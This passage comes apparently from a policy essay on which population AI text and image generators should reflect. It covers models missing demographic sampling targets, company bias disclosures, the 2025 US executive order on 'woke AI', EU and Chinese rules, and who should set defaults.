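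In one of the simplest tests, models had to answer 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. When each answer came from a separate request, five of the models had errors of the same size, about what they would get by answering 1 every time. A system that did this with a target of 70% women would show only women.

Zhao and colleagues also asked six models to describe a person wearing a coat, for use as an image prompt. They told the models what share of the descriptions should go to each sex and ethnic group, using US census figures. Each model wrote 1,000 descriptions in separate requests.

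| | Women | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated target | 50.5% | 57.5% | 20.0% | 12.6% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 41.8% | 0.0% | 24.7% | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.6% | 54.5% | 6.0% | 10.7% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.7% | 57.2% | 27.1% | 10.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3% | 70.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% | 17.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.2% | 51.3% | 42.9% | 1.1% | 4.7% |
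| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.7% | 45.0% | 10.3% | 15.6% | 29.1% |

The statistical test is strict. With 1,000 descriptions, a model fails if it misses the target for women by about four points. But even the closest model missed it by 11 points, and Llama 4 Scout wrote almost only about women. Qwen3-32B came within about seven points of every ethnic target but missed the target for sex by 20 points, so success with one attribute is weak evidence of success with another.

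Newer models have the same weakness. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. At the point in that range where the error was largest, the share of its numbers below that point differed by 72 percentage points from what an even spread would give.

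In their remedy, the model writes two strings of random-looking characters and compares them position by position. If the model overuses some characters, it tends to do so in both strings, so the comparison cancels much of the bias. The model turns the comparisons into a number between 0 and 1 and uses it to pick the group. With a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, this changed the share of women in the coat test from 78% to 48%, close to the target. The ethnic mix improved but remained far from its target, with 46% White people instead of 57.5% and 30% Hispanic people instead of 20%.

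Guo and colleagues want models to manage without outside tools, because they regard random sampling as a basic skill. A developer has no such reason to avoid tools. Ordinary software can draw a number *u* between 0 and 1 and use the census shares as cut-offs:

- below 0.575, the person is White
- from 0.575 to 0.775, Hispanic
- from 0.775 to 0.901, Black
- from 0.901 to 0.966, Asian
- above that, a member of another group

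If *u* is 0.81, the software adds "Black" to the prompt, so the language model doesn't make the choice. Over many requests, the prompts will match the target apart from random variation. The models' failures are therefore a reason to have software make the draw, but they don't show that a product can't follow a distribution. It is still difficult to get the image generator to follow each prompt equally well and to check the pictures afterwards.

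### What companies publish

Users can't tell whether a company follows a target unless the company publishes the target or at least reports who appears in its pictures. Google did some of this in 2024 for Imagen 3, the model it used when Gemini resumed generating pictures of people. It generated 100 images for each of 140 professions and used software to estimate the age, gender and skin tone of the people shown. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reported gender, race and skin tone for the image generator that replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. The table shows OpenAI's results for requests for one person and Google's results for the professions.

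| Model | Women | Lightest skin-tone group |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 14% | 90% |
| GPT-4o image generation | 21% | 59% |
| Imagen 2 | 30% | 71% |
| Imagen 3 | 36% | 59% |

Both companies' newer models produced more varied images than their older ones, but the figures don't show which company did better, because the prompts and skin-tone scales differed. A company's choice of prompts can also change the results for its own model. OpenAI described DALL·E 3 as leaning female in an early trial, but found only 14% women in this test.

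The gender figure is also an average over prompts that differ widely. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times with the GPT-4o generator, and only 46% of the prompts for one person produced both men and women. If every prompt had a 21% chance of producing a woman, fewer than 1% of prompts would produce 20 men. So many prompts must produce almost only men, and others almost only women.

OpenAI says that its data doesn't imply a single correct balance, but it scores variety by entropy, on a scale where 1 means equal shares for every category, and treats higher scores as progress, which amounts to favouring equal-category weighting. Yet its eventual goal for underspecified requests is pictures "more localized to any one user's particular location", which calls for a different target. A generator that matched Japan's population for every user in Japan would score close to 0 on race.

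The company's scores also improved while one very large group became rarer. Among individuals, the share whom the software classified as East Asian, Southeast Asian or Indian fell from 7% with DALL·E 3 to 4% with the new generator, although about 54% of the world's people live in Eastern, South-Eastern and Southern Asia. Variety increased mostly because the share of Black people rose from 0% to 19%.

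For requests such as "the founding fathers", OpenAI expected no variety and measured how often the people shown had the expected attributes, which rose from 92% to 97%. OpenAI also expects the model to follow a user who specifies an attribute, even if the result is historically inaccurate. The published measures thus use equal shares for open requests and the historical population for some requests about the past, with the user's wishes taking priority over both.

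Later documents contain much less on this subject. The card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports how well the system blocks forbidden content, but not who appears in ordinary pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* is similar, with results for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. In the GPT-4o addendum, OpenAI had promised to make its outputs more balanced "in the coming months", but neither later card provides figures that would show whether it did.

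Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) also don't report the sex, age or skin tone of the people the models draw, though both recommend the models for accurate work, including "historically accurate scenes". Both cards do compare the models with rivals on tasks such as editing and rendering text. The newer card refers readers to the underlying model's card for more about safety.

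The companies may still run such tests privately, but outside auditors don't know the target. They have reason to keep looking, because one outside audit found almost only white people in pictures from two of these companies' models. A company that publishes no figures also avoids the awkward question of which population those figures should match. That may be part of why the companies don't publish them, though neither has said so.

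### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, US President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order criticises diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it says includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs".

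The main example in Trump's executive order on government AI purchases comes from the Gemini episode. *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI*, an article on the conservative legal site Legal Insurrection, quotes the order's complaint that a model "changed the race or sex of historical figures", including popes and Vikings. The complaint implies that images of historical figures should reflect the population of the period depicted, and most people on either side of the argument about diversity would agree.

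For "draw a doctor", the order names no population. The word "manipulation" implies a baseline that somebody has departed from, and there are at least two candidates:

- If the baseline is what the model would have produced without intervention, the order favours leaving the default alone. But a finished product has no untouched version to compare its outputs with.
- If the baseline is the real world, an agency has to know whether that means the workforce, American residents or everyone alive. Showing equal numbers of female and male engineers would match residents but not the workforce.

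AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, an entry in an archive of AI laws, summarises the order's neutrality principle as a ban on developers intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in outputs. This focus on intention could produce odd results. A model that invents mostly female chief executives might pass if its developer never intended it, while a developer who deliberately matched the workforce would have to show that the correction wasn't ideological. The order exempts judgments that the user asks for or can readily see, so a target that the user declares seems safer than one the company hides.

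The phrase about representation appears in the order's statement of purpose rather than in its two principles, so its legal force is uncertain. The order covers language models, although its best-known example is about pictures. It clearly matters for a chatbot that writes prompts for an image generator, but perhaps not for an image generator that an agency buys separately.

In December 2025, the White House budget office followed with guidance titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, according to *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the guidance as in force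 since that date. The guidance will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

The guidance directs companies seeking federal contracts to measure and disclose political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Political bias differs from demographic mix, so a company might satisfy an agency without measuring which groups appear in its stories or pictures. Merve Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting companies evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

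The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) raises a different objection, that the order may suppress references to systemic racism and racial disparities. The risk for pictures is similar, because a company that fears losing contracts may find it safest to make no corrections, even when its default shows almost no Black doctors. Evidence of that effect would require comparing the same products before and after the order, which is hard if companies publish no figures.

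### Rules elsewhere

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes nearly the opposite approach for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It requires developers to use data that is sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, taking account of the people it will affect and the place where it will operate. The reference population is therefore the people the system will be used on. But this rule covers training and test data for consequential decisions, not who should appear when someone asks an ordinary image generator for a doctor.

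China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply more directly. They require providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and several other attributes when choosing training data and building models. They don't specify which population outputs should reflect. A provider could try to comply by matching the makeup of China's population, showing each group equally often or avoiding demeaning portrayals, and the rules don't rank these options.

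### Who has the standing to decide

A user's claim to decide is strongest when only she will see the output. For example, she can make every doctor in her private fantasy story a Kenyan woman without anyone's permission. Once the output reaches other people, she can't consent on behalf of the viewers or the groups shown. An advertiser who sets a target of no dark-skinned people is making a choice that harms others. American housing law already limits advertisers' choices by forbidding advertisements that indicate a racial preference.

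Companies can see how people use their products and can act quickly, as Google did when it paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people. But they have no mandate to decide how a society sees itself. Users can switch to a rival, but this is a weak check when they can't see the default and several products skew the same way. A company would have a stronger claim to set the default if it published its target, reasons and results, because outsiders could then contest the choice. By that standard, companies' claim has weakened since 2025.

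Public participation could supply some of the missing mandate. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. A company could use a similar process to decide who appears in its pictures. The organisers would first have to choose which public to consult, which raises the original question again. A group that makes up 1% of that public would have about ten of the 1,000 participants, even if it cared most about the outcome. Organisers could oversample the group or give it a separate say over its own portrayal, but they would need to justify that choice too.

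An elected government has a better claim than a company to make rules for everyone in its territory, and it can compel disclosure. It has a much weaker claim to dictate who may appear in a story, because that would be control of expression, and the next government would inherit the power. The American order is narrower than such a law. In effect, the government is acting as a very large customer and stating what it wants to buy, as a textbook publisher might. That role justifies conditions on the government's own purchases but not on what everyone else receives. A company may still apply the same settings to all its customers, because maintaining two versions costs money.

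A law could instead require companies to publish their default distributions and any target they follow, without prescribing the mix. Such a law would favour no reference population and leave users free to override the default. It would also give "manipulation" a testable meaning, since an agency could compare the outputs with the company's declared target.
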